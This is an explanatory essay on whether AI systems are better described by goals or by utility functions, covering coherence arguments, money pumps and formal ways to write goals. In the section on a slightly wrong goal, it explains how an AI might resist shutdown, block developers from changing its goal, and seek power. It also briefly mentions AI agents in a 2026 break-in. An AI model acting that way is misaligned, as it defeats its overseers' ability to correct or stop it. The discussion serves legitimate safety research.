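# Describing AI Systems by Their Goals Instead of by Utility Functions

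## Goals, utility functions and why the difference matters for AI

People often explain behaviour by naming goals, as when they say that a cat is trying to get at the fish or that a company wants a larger market share. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) reason about machines in the same way, and since the 2000s many of them have represented a machine's goals with a utility function, a tool from economics and decision theory that assigns a number to every possible outcome. The two descriptions are not equivalent, because every pattern of behaviour fits some utility function, including behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed. It therefore matters which description an argument about dangerous AI relies on.

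A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees. A chess program looks through possible continuations and plays the move it rates highest. A person saves for a house. The person surely wants something, and few people would seriously say the same of the thermostat, but even specialists disagree about the chess program.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that a chess program has a goal. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that won't go easy on opponents whatever they do, and that switches to another plan as soon as they block one. MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean only that a system keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term result, and does not claim that Stockfish has feelings about winning. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* makes the same point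 with a blender. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

*Chess bots do not have goals* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, takes the opposite view. A chess bot does not look for more games to win, bait weak opponents into blunders, or object when an opponent makes an illegal move. "Trying to win" predicts very well which legal moves it will choose, but predicts almost nothing else about its behaviour. A MIRI employee replied that chess programs are safe because they can do so few things, and that this is not a reason to say they have no goals. Both sides describe the behaviour of chess programs correctly, but they disagree about how much of the world a goal must cover to count as a goal. MIRI's definition of goal-oriented behaviour does not specify this.

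### The vocabulary of decision theory

A *policy* is the complete rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed so far. The thermostat's policy fits on one line. The chess program's policy, written out in full, would be a table with a move for every position it could encounter. A policy specifies everything the system would do, but not why it would do it.

A *reward* is a number that a training process assigns to what a system has just done. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Reward shapes how the system behaves, but it need not be what the trained system pursues. *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that a chess bot receives no reward for winning after its training has ended.

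An *outcome* is whatever an agent's preferences compare. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of outcome. A world-state is the condition of the world at one moment, and a world-trajectory is the whole course of the world from beginning to end. For example, "the room is at 20 degrees at noon" states a fact about a world-state, while "the room never fell below 20 degrees all winter" states a fact about a trajectory.

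A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, so that an observer can describe the agent's choices as maximising the expected number, meaning the average weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with three holidays where such numbers come from. Suppose that someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The ranking does not reveal whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, offer her a lottery that ends in either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds whether she gets the lottery or a certain trip to Bangkok. Say that this happens at a chance of 3/4. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, then

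u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, and the numbers still describe the same preferences.

This procedure takes for granted that she judges lotteries by their expected utility. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what her preferences must be like for that to hold. Their four conditions, or axioms, which the AI researcher Abram Demski sets out in short form, come to this in plain words:

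- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. She is never simply unable to compare.
- Transitivity: if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if Bangkok lies between the other two, some lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok. No option is so good or so bad that it falls off the scale.
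- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves her preference as it was. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely. The axioms do not limit what the agent may like, and they do not require it to represent utility as a number internally.

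Coherence arguments also assume that a system has preferences, and do not show that it does. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) describes a robot that only twitches, and finds it hard to say that the robot prefers anything. One could define its preferences as whatever it would choose after long thought, but the same definition would apply to a thermostat or a rock.

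Philosophers dispute whether a rational agent must obey the axioms, completeness in particular. It is not obvious that a rational person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. A well-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Imagine an agent that finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. It starts with A, willingly swaps A for B and then B for C, and finally gives up C plus a small sum to get A back. It now has what it started with, minus the money, and a trader could repeat the cycle. This is a coherence argument, meaning an argument that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will make choices that are worse by its own standards. Such arguments brought utility functions into the study of AI, because a very capable system presumably would not let itself be exploited in this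 way.

### Design objectives and a system's own goals

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) distinguishes a system's design objective, which is what it was designed or selected to do well, from its own goals, which are what the system itself is trying to achieve. Given this distinction, we can't infer that a thermostat wants the room warm because it is there to keep the room warm, or that a program wants to win because engineers trained it to win.

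Ngo gives the example of ants and bees, whose evolved instincts let them contribute to complex, layered societies without needing to understand what those societies are for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". In 2020, Ngo applied the phrase to image classifiers and said it probably also applied to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two systems trained to play video games at a high level. A calculator is the extreme case, since it answers arithmetic questions without wanting to.

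A system can also have goals that only loosely match its design objective. Natural selection favoured humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up with many goals, most of which are something else. MIRI's example is the taste for sugar and fat, which once led people to nutritious food and now leads them to junk food. An insect, by contrast, serves its design objective without having it as a goal. Knowing what developers trained an AI system to do therefore does not settle whether it has a goal, or which one.

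A system without a goal can still do harm. Ngo imagines an agent that trades stocks very well but doesn't understand how its trading affects society. It could gain a great deal of power without aiming for it. He is mainly concerned with systems that seek influence on purpose, and the danger they pose depends on what goals they have.

### A slightly wrong goal

The subject matters because of a worry that Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, calls the Misspecified Goal argument. According to this argument, very intelligent AI systems will be able to make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will work against the people who built them.

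In MIRI's illustration of how this conclusion comes about, an AI system has the goal of moving a ball up a hill. It compares plans by how reliably they get the ball to the top, so it chooses one that goes around the wall in its path. A person standing in the path is the same kind of obstacle. So is a developer who tries to change the goal because it is not quite what she intended, since a system with a different goal might leave the ball where it is. Switching the system off would also stop the ball. Shah quotes the standard line, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The system does not need to fear death to avoid being switched off, because planning to reach its goal is reason enough. A more capable system will make better plans for dealing with such obstacles, and those plans may well include acquiring power and resources, since both help with most goals.

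Shah accepts this argument on the condition that the AI has goals. The argument fails if "goal" is replaced with "utility function", because a utility function can be slightly wrong without causing a catastrophe. For example, a utility function might assign 1 to some complete histories of the world and 0 to all the others. Changing the value of one history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe from 0 to 1 would make the function slightly wrong, but the only harm would be a stubbed toe. The catastrophes that worry people come from errors about high-level matters, such as whether humans care that their experiences reflect reality. Only a small, special set of utility functions can be wrong in that way, and they are the ones that correspond to goals in the ordinary sense. Shah concludes that the argument is better stated in terms of a slightly incorrect goal.

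An AI may have goals in the ordinary sense but not the kind the argument requires. A commenter on *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* observes that an AI which optimises only within a chess game can reliably find strong moves and still do nothing to avoid being turned off. An agent pursues instrumental goals because they help with something else, and final goals for their own sake. Ngo states more generally that self-preservation and resources become dangerous instrumental goals only for an agent whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from them, and which will pursue those final goals even to extreme outcomes. An agent may never develop these dangerous instrumental goals if it cares about small and local matters, about following certain rules, or about remaining subordinate to humans.

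The argument requires a system with a large-scale goal about the wider world that it pursues despite obstacles. One argument that capable AI systems will be like this is based on coherence. A superintelligent system would not make exploitable mistakes, so we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximiser, and such maximisers are dangerous. Shah replies that looking like a maximiser does not constrain a system's behaviour at all, since even the twitching robot looks like one.

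Another answer, which is harder to dismiss and doesn't depend on a theorem, is that people will build systems with large-scale goals because such systems are useful. MIRI notes that the leading AI companies are openly trying to do so, and adds that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. A commenter under Shah's post on intuitions argued that once some people have such agents, others will build their own to compete. Shah thought this was a good argument, and that it widens the range of remedies, because if the danger depends on what people choose to build, they might choose to build something else.

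### How the discussion arose

Early warnings about intelligent machines were mostly speculation. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, this changed in the 2000s, when writers on AI risk began using decision theory. One influential paper from that period, Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, defined an AI as a system with goals and argued from this definition that it would turn those goals into a utility function. Later discussions often inferred the goals from the utility function instead. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) traced the rational, utility-directed agent of this literature to an idealised model of human decision makers, and thought it a poor guide to the AI systems that engineers were producing.

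Shah raised the question of goals explicitly in a series of posts in late 2018. In February 2019 Ngo examined the disagreement and judged Shah broadly right. He proposed that people stop using formal coherence to predict real-world behaviour and speak of goal-directedness instead, a term he liked partly because its subjective element is obvious. He later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherence he had used, though he stood by his overall argument. In a longer piece in 2020, he suggested describing an agent's goals in terms of the agent's own concepts.

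A literature review in January 2021 turned the accumulated intuitions into tests for any definition of goal-directedness. One test is that the definition cannot simply treat goals as the set of all utility functions. Two months later, Grace (2021) defended the older view in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which defines being goal-directed as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

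The matter remains unsettled. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and treats it as a sign of how well a formal model fits the system. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) proposes replacing utility functions with goal-models, which are an agent's internal models of how it wants the world to be. He calls the idea "inchoate".

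A plainer notion of goals is worth adopting only if it answers three questions that utility functions leave open. The first is which systems have goals and how to test for them. The second is which goals would make a capable system dangerous to the people around it. The third is which goals are possible, since human goals may be a small and unrepresentative sample.

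## Why a utility function can be found for any behaviour

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah gives a short proof, credited to earlier work, that every pattern of behaviour fits some utility function. Defenders of utility functions mostly accept the proof, but they deny that it affects their reasons for expecting capable AI systems to pursue goals.

### Shah's construction

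Start with the system's policy, and call everything that has happened so far the history h. Then define a utility function that depends only on whether the system does what it was going to do anyway:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy chooses action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility of a whole run is the sum of the utilities at each step. A system that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which gives the highest possible total, and any departure lowers that total because it gets 0. The policy therefore maximises U, whatever the policy is.

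Suppose that a robot can twitch, walk or speak, and that its policy is always to twitch. The utility function U gives 1 point for each action that matches the policy and 0 for any other. Over three steps the robot scores 3, whereas walking at the second step would lower its score to 2. No sequence of actions scores more than 3, so the robot maximises U perfectly. The same construction works for Shah's other examples, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A" and an agent whose response to each possible history someone picked at random.

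This version can fail when a run can end early, as someone who helped write the earlier paper pointed out under Shah's post. Suppose rain will ruin the robot after step three unless it walks indoors at step two, in which case it lasts for ten steps. It gets no point for walking, but it can twitch at the other nine steps and score 9 instead of 3. U therefore favours walking, which this robot never does. Giving 0 at every step from the first one where the robot departs from the twitching policy fixes this. Walking indoors then scores 1 and staying in the rain scores 3, so the twitching policy is optimal again.

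The fact that a robot maximises U doesn't mean it wants anything. One commenter worried that a twitching robot might gather resources so that it could keep twitching. Shah agreed that a superintelligent system trying to maximise the amount of twitching would be a threat, but a set of motors wired to a random number generator isn't trying to do that. If the robot breaks down on Thursday, then the function it was maximising all along is one that assigns 1 to breaking down on Thursday. An observer has to know the behaviour before writing down the function, so the observer can't use the function to predict what the robot will do.

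Intelligence doesn't obviously change this. Shah imagines a system with an excellent model of the world, including how to bring about different outcomes, but the model has no effect on the system's actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about builders, and one can't deduce it from the system's intelligence. A critic argued from physics that a policy with a random entry for every history would need a table larger than the universe, so real systems must be more orderly. This does rule out most policies, but a robot that twitches at random needs no table and would be easy to build.

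Shah says the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is useful for shortening descriptions of an agent's choices. With ten possible outcomes, a list of what the agent would choose from each pair has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes gives the same information. Adding lotteries over the outcomes creates infinitely many options to compare, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers are still enough to describe its choices, and the theorem doesn't limit which ten numbers they are.

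He adds a thought experiment for anyone who hopes to conclude more from it. In a universe without chance, where an AI could predict everything perfectly, there would be no lotteries, and little would remain of the axioms except transitivity. An AI that is dangerous in our universe would presumably be dangerous there too, but it is hard to believe that transitivity alone could make it dangerous.

### States, trajectories and a circular trip

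An obvious objection is that the construction should not let an agent value entire histories. Coherence arguments get their appeal from money pumps, and people do not normally defend an agent caught in one by supposing that it likes making trades that lose it money. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo asks what it would take to rule out this defence.

His example is an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent ends up where it started, with $150 less. The dollars stand for anything the agent values.

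If outcomes are world-trajectories, the agent has done nothing incoherent, because it may value going round in a circle more than staying at home. Grace gives the everyday example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly back. The airline has not exploited them. On this reading, no set of choices could be incoherent, since some utility function gives its highest value to exactly those trajectories in which the agent made them.

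If outcomes are world-states, the trip does count against the agent. Ngo requires that the utility of each state equal a fixed value for that state plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this kind of condition a Bellman equation. In a simplified form, let v(F), v(J) and v(B) be what it is worth to the agent, in dollars, to be in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. It could have stayed put for free at each stop, so its payments imply

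v(J) − v(F) ≥ 50,
v(B) − v(J) ≥ 50,
v(F) − v(B) ≥ 50.

Adding the three lines gives 0 ≥ 150, so no such values exist, and we can tell this without knowing anything else about the agent. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates such local checks with a stored list of numbers in which each entry should be the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, the list is corrupt, whatever the rest contains.

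This is the sort of visible mistake that defenders of coherence arguments have in mind. But a definition in terms of states also excludes sensible goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants her book to have a reader in every year of the coming millennium. No single moment contains the information needed to tell whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to him a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song, and who would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that the rest had been played. People who try to act virtuously or follow moral rules also care about how outcomes are reached, as almost everyone does some of the time.

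Even setting those goals aside, the trip doesn't return the agent to exactly the state it left, because the agent is now slightly older and remembers the journey. It went from F to J to B to F′, and it could value F′ far more than F. Similarly, if someone refused an ice cream and accepted the same offer a second later, we would call that inconsistent, but technically the second offer was of an ice cream plus the memory of having refused one. Philosophers call this way of splitting up options "fine individuation". One proposed remedy is to ask the person whether the difference mattered to them. That works well enough for people, but it means no longer relying on behaviour alone to detect incoherence.

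We could count outcomes as the same whenever they match in the features that humans consider important. Ngo thinks the claim that capable agents look coherent would then have some content, but that the theorems would no longer support it, because they don't specify which features humans consider important. Although no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, he concedes that a very capable AI probably would, since the better it fulfils its present function, the more it would lose by changing it.

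### Testing what a system would have done

The fact that no situation recurs gives the argument from histories less support when the system is software. One critic told Shah that the argument works less well once we specify what a system would do in every situation it might have faced, and that in practice we can specify this quite well.

Engineers can save a program's state, offer it an apple or a banana, and then restore the saved state before offering a banana or a cherry, and again before offering a cherry or an apple. Suppose it picks the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherry, and the cherry over the apple. It can't be responding to the earlier offers, because it has no memory of them. Someone could still say that it values an apple differently depending on which fruit is beside it, but that explanation is much more strained than one based on a sunburn.

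Shah accepted that expected utility maximisation is not an empty description when we have this kind of evidence. He thought this might be a reason to change his title to say that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk. He still held that they don't imply it without further assumptions about the structure of the world or the space of utility functions. His example of the twitching robot supports this conclusion. The robot twitches whatever anyone offers it, so it never reveals a circular preference and would pass every test of this kind.

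### What strong optimisation would remove

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI whose writing Shah was answering, says in a passage quoted by Ngo that violations of coherence correspond to behaviour that is destructive or worse than some easily found alternative. He says that strong and general enough optimisation will remove such behaviour, at least where the mistake is so easy to compute that a human could predict it. Other things being equal, then, we should not expect to predict any specific incoherence in a highly optimised agent.

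Shah doesn't dispute this, since a superintelligent agent could notice any wasteful inconsistency in itself that we could. He disputes the conclusion drawn from it, because a system with no visible incoherence may still be any of the systems in his examples.

One defender of Yudkowsky complained that critics attack the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which Yudkowsky's essay never mentions. He added that it is easy to object that this theorem takes probabilities and preferences for granted if one hasn't looked at the other theorems. Shah answered that he had read the essay carefully before writing, and chose that theorem because it is the best understood and the one he most often saw people misuse. The choice of theorem probably matters less than this exchange suggests. Any theorem that starts with a set of outcomes requires someone to decide what the outcomes are, and that decision is where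 Ngo's dilemma arises.

Another commenter proposed explicitly considering only utility functions that depend on the state of the world and not on the agent's actions, in an environment that keeps no log of those actions. Shah's construction does not work under these conditions. Shah replied that he would first want to know why an AI system should have preferences over world-states. He thinks there are reasons to expect something like this, for instance that humans will want such systems. But someone who accepts such a reason already has grounds to expect goal-directed behaviour, so the theorem adds little.

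Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, interprets Yudkowsky differently. Kosoy thinks he meant that any agent we already assume to have goals must maximise expected utility, which makes expected utility the right mathematics for studying it. On this reading, he wasn't trying to prove that intelligent systems have goals. Kosoy's separate reason for assuming goals is that protecting the world from dangerous AI would require sophisticated long-term plans, and the ability to generate such plans is goal-directed almost by definition.

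This reading makes the coherence argument valid but much more modest. Shah agrees that the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think, but maintains that readers of Yudkowsky's essays come away believing the stronger claim. Kosoy also admits that knowing that goal-directed agents are utility maximisers "doesn't buy us much" without further constraints, and concludes that researchers should look for better assumptions. The 2019 reply *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore a connection is to allow only simple utility functions, which would exclude the agent with a random response to every history but is unlikely to exclude the robot that always twitches.

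### Coherence as a pressure

Grace objects that Shah's argument is about logical implication, when it should be about probability. The construction shows only that coherence never reduces the probability of any behaviour to zero. This weak result is compatible with coherence making some behaviour much more likely than the rest.

Her main argument is that a system isn't coherent just because an observer can rationalise its behaviour. Its coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has inside. She asks us to imagine two cars parked in driveways, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple has settled the argument.

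She applies this to an imaginary program, Assistant-Bot, that shops for its user. It agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that no longer includes mornings, when the basic one cost $5. One can always say that Assistant-Bot wanted exactly this sequence, or that it likes agreeing to things. But suppose its internal motivations are really to get the user a gym membership, to get a better one, and to save money, and that it weighs these differently from one comparison to the next. Then by its own preferences it is giving away money for nothing, so both it and its makers have a reason to change it, and more coherent rivals may outcompete it.

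An agent that becomes coherent could in principle end up wanting anything, but Grace expects its preferences to stay close to the old ones. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on twelve than start wanting some exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated such as riding a dolphin. The coherent agent resembles the old one but wastes less, and waste is what kept the old one from moving the world steadily in any direction. Grace compares the incoherent agent to a company that rotates through three chief executives with different priorities, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its core business the next. She concludes that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour in the ordinary sense, and therefore at least weakly towards risk.

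This is a better argument than the one Shah set out to refute, but it makes two assumptions that coherence doesn't guarantee. The first is that the system has something inside it that functions as preferences. Grace grants that the arguments may not apply to a system that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways. The second is that those preferences already concern fairly normal things. She thinks they will, because AI systems that have preferences probably start out caring about things like money, points and clicks. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already coherent, so it has no internal pressure to change. The pressure might well come from its owner instead, if it pays $15 on a Tuesday for a ball that she had refused to buy for $13.

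Grace also doesn't know how strong the force is. Humans are still inconsistent in some choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary from the research group that published her essay, describes a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, in systems that already have some minimal level of goal-directedness. In discussion with Grace, Shah treated his argument mainly as a limit on the reasons people can give for expecting goal-directed AI. He did not think that on its own it should greatly change anyone's estimate of how likely such AI is.

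### The argument about training in 2026

The dispute started again in 2026 in the comments on Shah's post. One commenter argued that Shah's objection had missed the point of the original argument, which was about what happens to systems in training. An agent that will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, and an apple for a cherry can lose three cents each time round. In almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes, going in circles like this earns a worse grade, so training removes it, much as natural selection produced animals that mostly behave as if they ranked their desires.

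Someone could answer that the agent might overwhelmingly prefer histories that contain circular trades. The commenter replied that training would eliminate such preferences too, because an agent that acted on them would waste energy and score badly. The commenter added that this was why the AI agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, succeeded instead of being sidetracked by arbitrary preferences about each local decision.

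A second commenter replied that the argument for danger has two parts. The first is that outcomes matter to the agent, for a reason the argument still has to supply. The second is that a highly competent agent will pursue dangerous instrumental goals if outcomes matter to it. Shah's point is only that the second part isn't enough by itself, because some desires don't lead to anything frightening however competently an agent satisfies them. For example, an agent might want to avoid all planning and act at random from moment to moment. Training that grades outcomes can supply the reason the first part needs, and the reply noted that developers already train AI systems this way, especially in reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

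The two commenters disagree less about AI than their tone suggests. The second very strongly expects that, by default, powerful future systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes. They disagree about where that expectation comes from. If it comes from how developers train these systems, it isn't a theorem, and the second commenter thinks this creates an important opportunity for technical AI safety work.

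I find the second commenter more convincing. The argument from training assumes an environment that grades later outcomes, and developers choose whether to use one. Training also removes only those preferences that put the agent at a disadvantage during training. A circular trade costs the agent three cents each time round, but a preference for finishing a task without deceiving anyone is also a preference over histories, and training would not remove it where honesty was no disadvantage. If developers graded how the agent did the task as well as the result, training could strengthen that preference.

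Other commenters then argued over what "coherent" means. If it means that an agent skilfully satisfies its own preferences, whatever they are about, coherence can't establish that the agent has goals. Goal-directedness follows easily if "coherent" instead means effectively bringing about future outcomes, but mostly because that definition already includes it.

### Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

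All of this assumes that an agent that violates the axioms is open to exploitation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies this, and he and a co-author made the case in a 2023 essay, *There are no coherence theorems*. People often cite theorems to claim that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than some other available strategy. Thornley argues that the theorems they cite don't establish this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, is about agents that satisfy the axioms, and doesn't show that an agent violating them will lose anything. Showing that requires a separate money pump against each axiom, and he thinks the one against completeness fails.

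Suppose a woman has no preference between a job as a teacher and a job as a nurse. She isn't exactly indifferent, because adding £500 to the teacher's salary doesn't make her prefer teaching. She prefers the better-paid teaching job to the ordinary one, but can't rank either against nursing. If she is offered the better-paid teaching job, she has no preference against swapping it for nursing, or against then swapping nursing for the ordinary teaching job. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with a teaching job that pays £500 less and gets nothing in return.

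She can avoid this without deciding how nursing compares with teaching. She only has to refuse the last swap, because she has already turned down something she strictly prefers to the ordinary teaching job. A comment under *Why Not Subagents* defends a policy of this kind, the Caprice Rule. An agent that follows the rule avoids dominated strategies and otherwise chooses freely between options it can't rank. When there is no risk of a money pump, it may reliably take the better-paid teaching job over the ordinary one and still pick at random between either of them and nursing. Its preferences stay incomplete, so no single utility function represents them, but nobody can money-pump it.

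The same comment raises the objection that the rule sometimes requires foresight. Suppose the woman starts with the ordinary teaching job and could swap it for nursing, then swap nursing for the better-paid teaching job. If she declines the first swap, she keeps the ordinary job even though a strictly better one was available, but she has to look two swaps ahead to see this. Real agents are sometimes short-sighted and will miss such opportunities, so they may have an incentive to complete their preferences after all.

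That is a fair reply, but it changes the argument from a proof into a claim about incentives, like Grace's. The incentive is strongest for agents that plan badly, but coherence arguments are supposed to apply most to very capable agents. A system that can look several trades ahead can have incomplete preferences without losing anything as a result.

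## Other ways to write down a goal

Suppose a medieval town wants a cathedral and has to write this goal down for a builder who will follow it literally. A utility function would have to score even the worlds in which nobody builds anything. Researchers have proposed several other ways to write down a goal. Some are utility functions in a more convenient notation, and others leave out information that a utility function contains.

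### Utility functions with restrictions

The smallest change is to keep utility functions but exclude those that don't look like goals. In his post on intuitions about goal-directed behaviour, Shah wanted to count "human well-being" as a goal, but not "pick actions that start with the letter A" or carrying out one particular policy. He had no theory of which utility functions should count as goals.

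Restricting utility functions to states of the world, as a commenter proposed to Shah, would rule out both of the things he excludes, because they concern the agent's own actions. It would also rule out a mason's wish to carve every capital by hand, which most people would call a goal. Allowing only simple functions would probably still let in the twitching robot, but Shah expected an agent with a utility function explicitly written inside it to usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly short.

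A short function for the cathedral might add up its capacity, its height and the years it stands, and subtract the cost. The builder would estimate these for each plan and choose the one with the highest expected total. This works for anything the town can measure separately, but works badly for beauty, which depends on how the parts fit together.

### Goals in the system's own concepts

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo proposes that an agent's goals can refer to any concept the agent has, whether it concerns an outcome, a rule or the agent's own thinking. For example, a mason may want to finish the cathedral, deal honestly with the quarry, and never send an apprentice up an unsafe scaffold. All three are goals in this sense, and he can have them without ranking every possible world.

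Concepts also come with a context. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten and be 1% more likely to get at least one. Ngo thinks most people would never consider this, because their goal is "get a coffee", not "ensure that I have coffee with maximum probability". A commenter objected that this describes a less determined agent, not a different goal. Ngo grants that the difference is partly in how the agent thinks about its goal.

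Another commenter asked whether such goals are really utility functions over groups of outcomes that the agent can't tell apart using its concepts. Two cathedrals that differ only in the origin of one hidden stone would then count as the same outcome. Ngo liked the idea of grouping outcomes but doubted it would fit every concept, and he thought moral rules would be hard to express this way. He also warned that talk of utility functions gives "an illusion of mathematical transparency".

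Nobody can yet write down an artificial system's goal in the form Ngo proposes, because this would require finding the system's concepts and saying what a concept is. He admits that predicting behaviour from an agent's concepts looks "intractably difficult".

### Conditions in a planning language

Engineers can already write goals for planning software in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. PDDL describes the world through facts, relations and numbers, and a goal is a condition on them. For the cathedral, the condition might be that the nave has a roof, the tower stands and the altar is in the choir. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that ends with all of this true and meets each action's requirements, such as having the walls up before putting on the roof.

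Writing a goal as a condition suits goals with many definite parts. However, a condition is either true or false, so if the goal is to build a cathedral, an ugly one satisfies the condition as fully as a beautiful one. The AI researcher Alex Flint defines optimisation using target sets, which have the same limitation.

Linear temporal logic extends such conditions to whole histories. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a formula in this logic as a function that assigns each trajectory a 1 or a 0. A commenter on Ngo's 2020 essay suggested using the logic for goals because it can express both "reach one of these states" and "never enter this state", which resembles a moral rule. The commenter noted that temporal logic on its own can't express a preference for one permitted outcome over another. The town could use it to demand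 that someone eventually repairs every leak that ever appears in the roof. A popular alternative is a reward machine, which assigns rewards as the agent passes through a finite set of stages. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), reward machines can't express requirements over an infinite sequence, such as the one about the roof.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses PDDL goals to work out what an imperfect planner is trying to do. The paper models a planner that searches ahead up to a random limit, carries out the partial plan it found, and then plans again. The inference program keeps a set of guesses, each combining a possible goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to guesses that predict what happens next. In one maze, an agent that wants a blue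 gem uses its first key too early and can no longer reach the gem, but the program still identifies the blue gem as its goal.

In a pilot study, eight people watched ten runs in this kind of maze and judged what the agent wanted. The program's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that treats mistakes as random slips in action. On a harder task with 20 possible goals, the program ranked the true goal first in 87% of cases after three quarters of a run, while the older method did so in 5%.

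The older method did so badly there because its calculations hadn't converged. A version that was given the runs in advance scored 100%. Both methods used the same goals, which an agent either achieves or doesn't, so the experiment is better evidence for modelling imperfect planning than for preferring logical conditions to utility functions. The planning language did help by letting the researchers use fast general-purpose planners. The program also had to choose from a short list of goals that the researchers supplied, while people's possible goals have no such limit.

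### Goals as small programs

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games in a virtual version of a child's bedroom, and translated 98 of the games into programs by hand. Each program reads a record of what the player did and returns a score. It must specify how the game is played and scored, and may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. In one game, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

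A program for the cathedral could award ten points for each section of vault that the masons build after finishing its buttresses, subtract fifty for a collapse, and stop scoring at the first Mass. To use it, a builder would predict the history each plan would produce and choose a plan with a high score. The program is therefore a utility function over histories, but it is short enough for the townspeople to read and change. Unlike a condition on the finished building, it can specify the order and manner of the work.

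The games suggest that people put goals together from reusable parts. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. Davidson and colleagues then built a generator of new games and had 100 people rate both its games and the human ones. Ratings did not differ significantly between human games and generated games of a similar type on any of seven measures, including fun and human-likeness. Raters found the generated games less fun to play and less human-like when they were of types that no participant had invented.

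These results probably make the format look more general than it is, because the instructions required a scoring system and the researchers left out games that needed too much interpretation. They say it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. "Build a cathedral worthy of the town" is no easier to write that way.

Engineers now use language models to write similar programs for training robots. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that a precise program can still be misaligned with the intended behaviour if its available variables leave out something important. For example, if the cathedral program could only count stones, the builder might put up an enormous wall instead of a cathedral.

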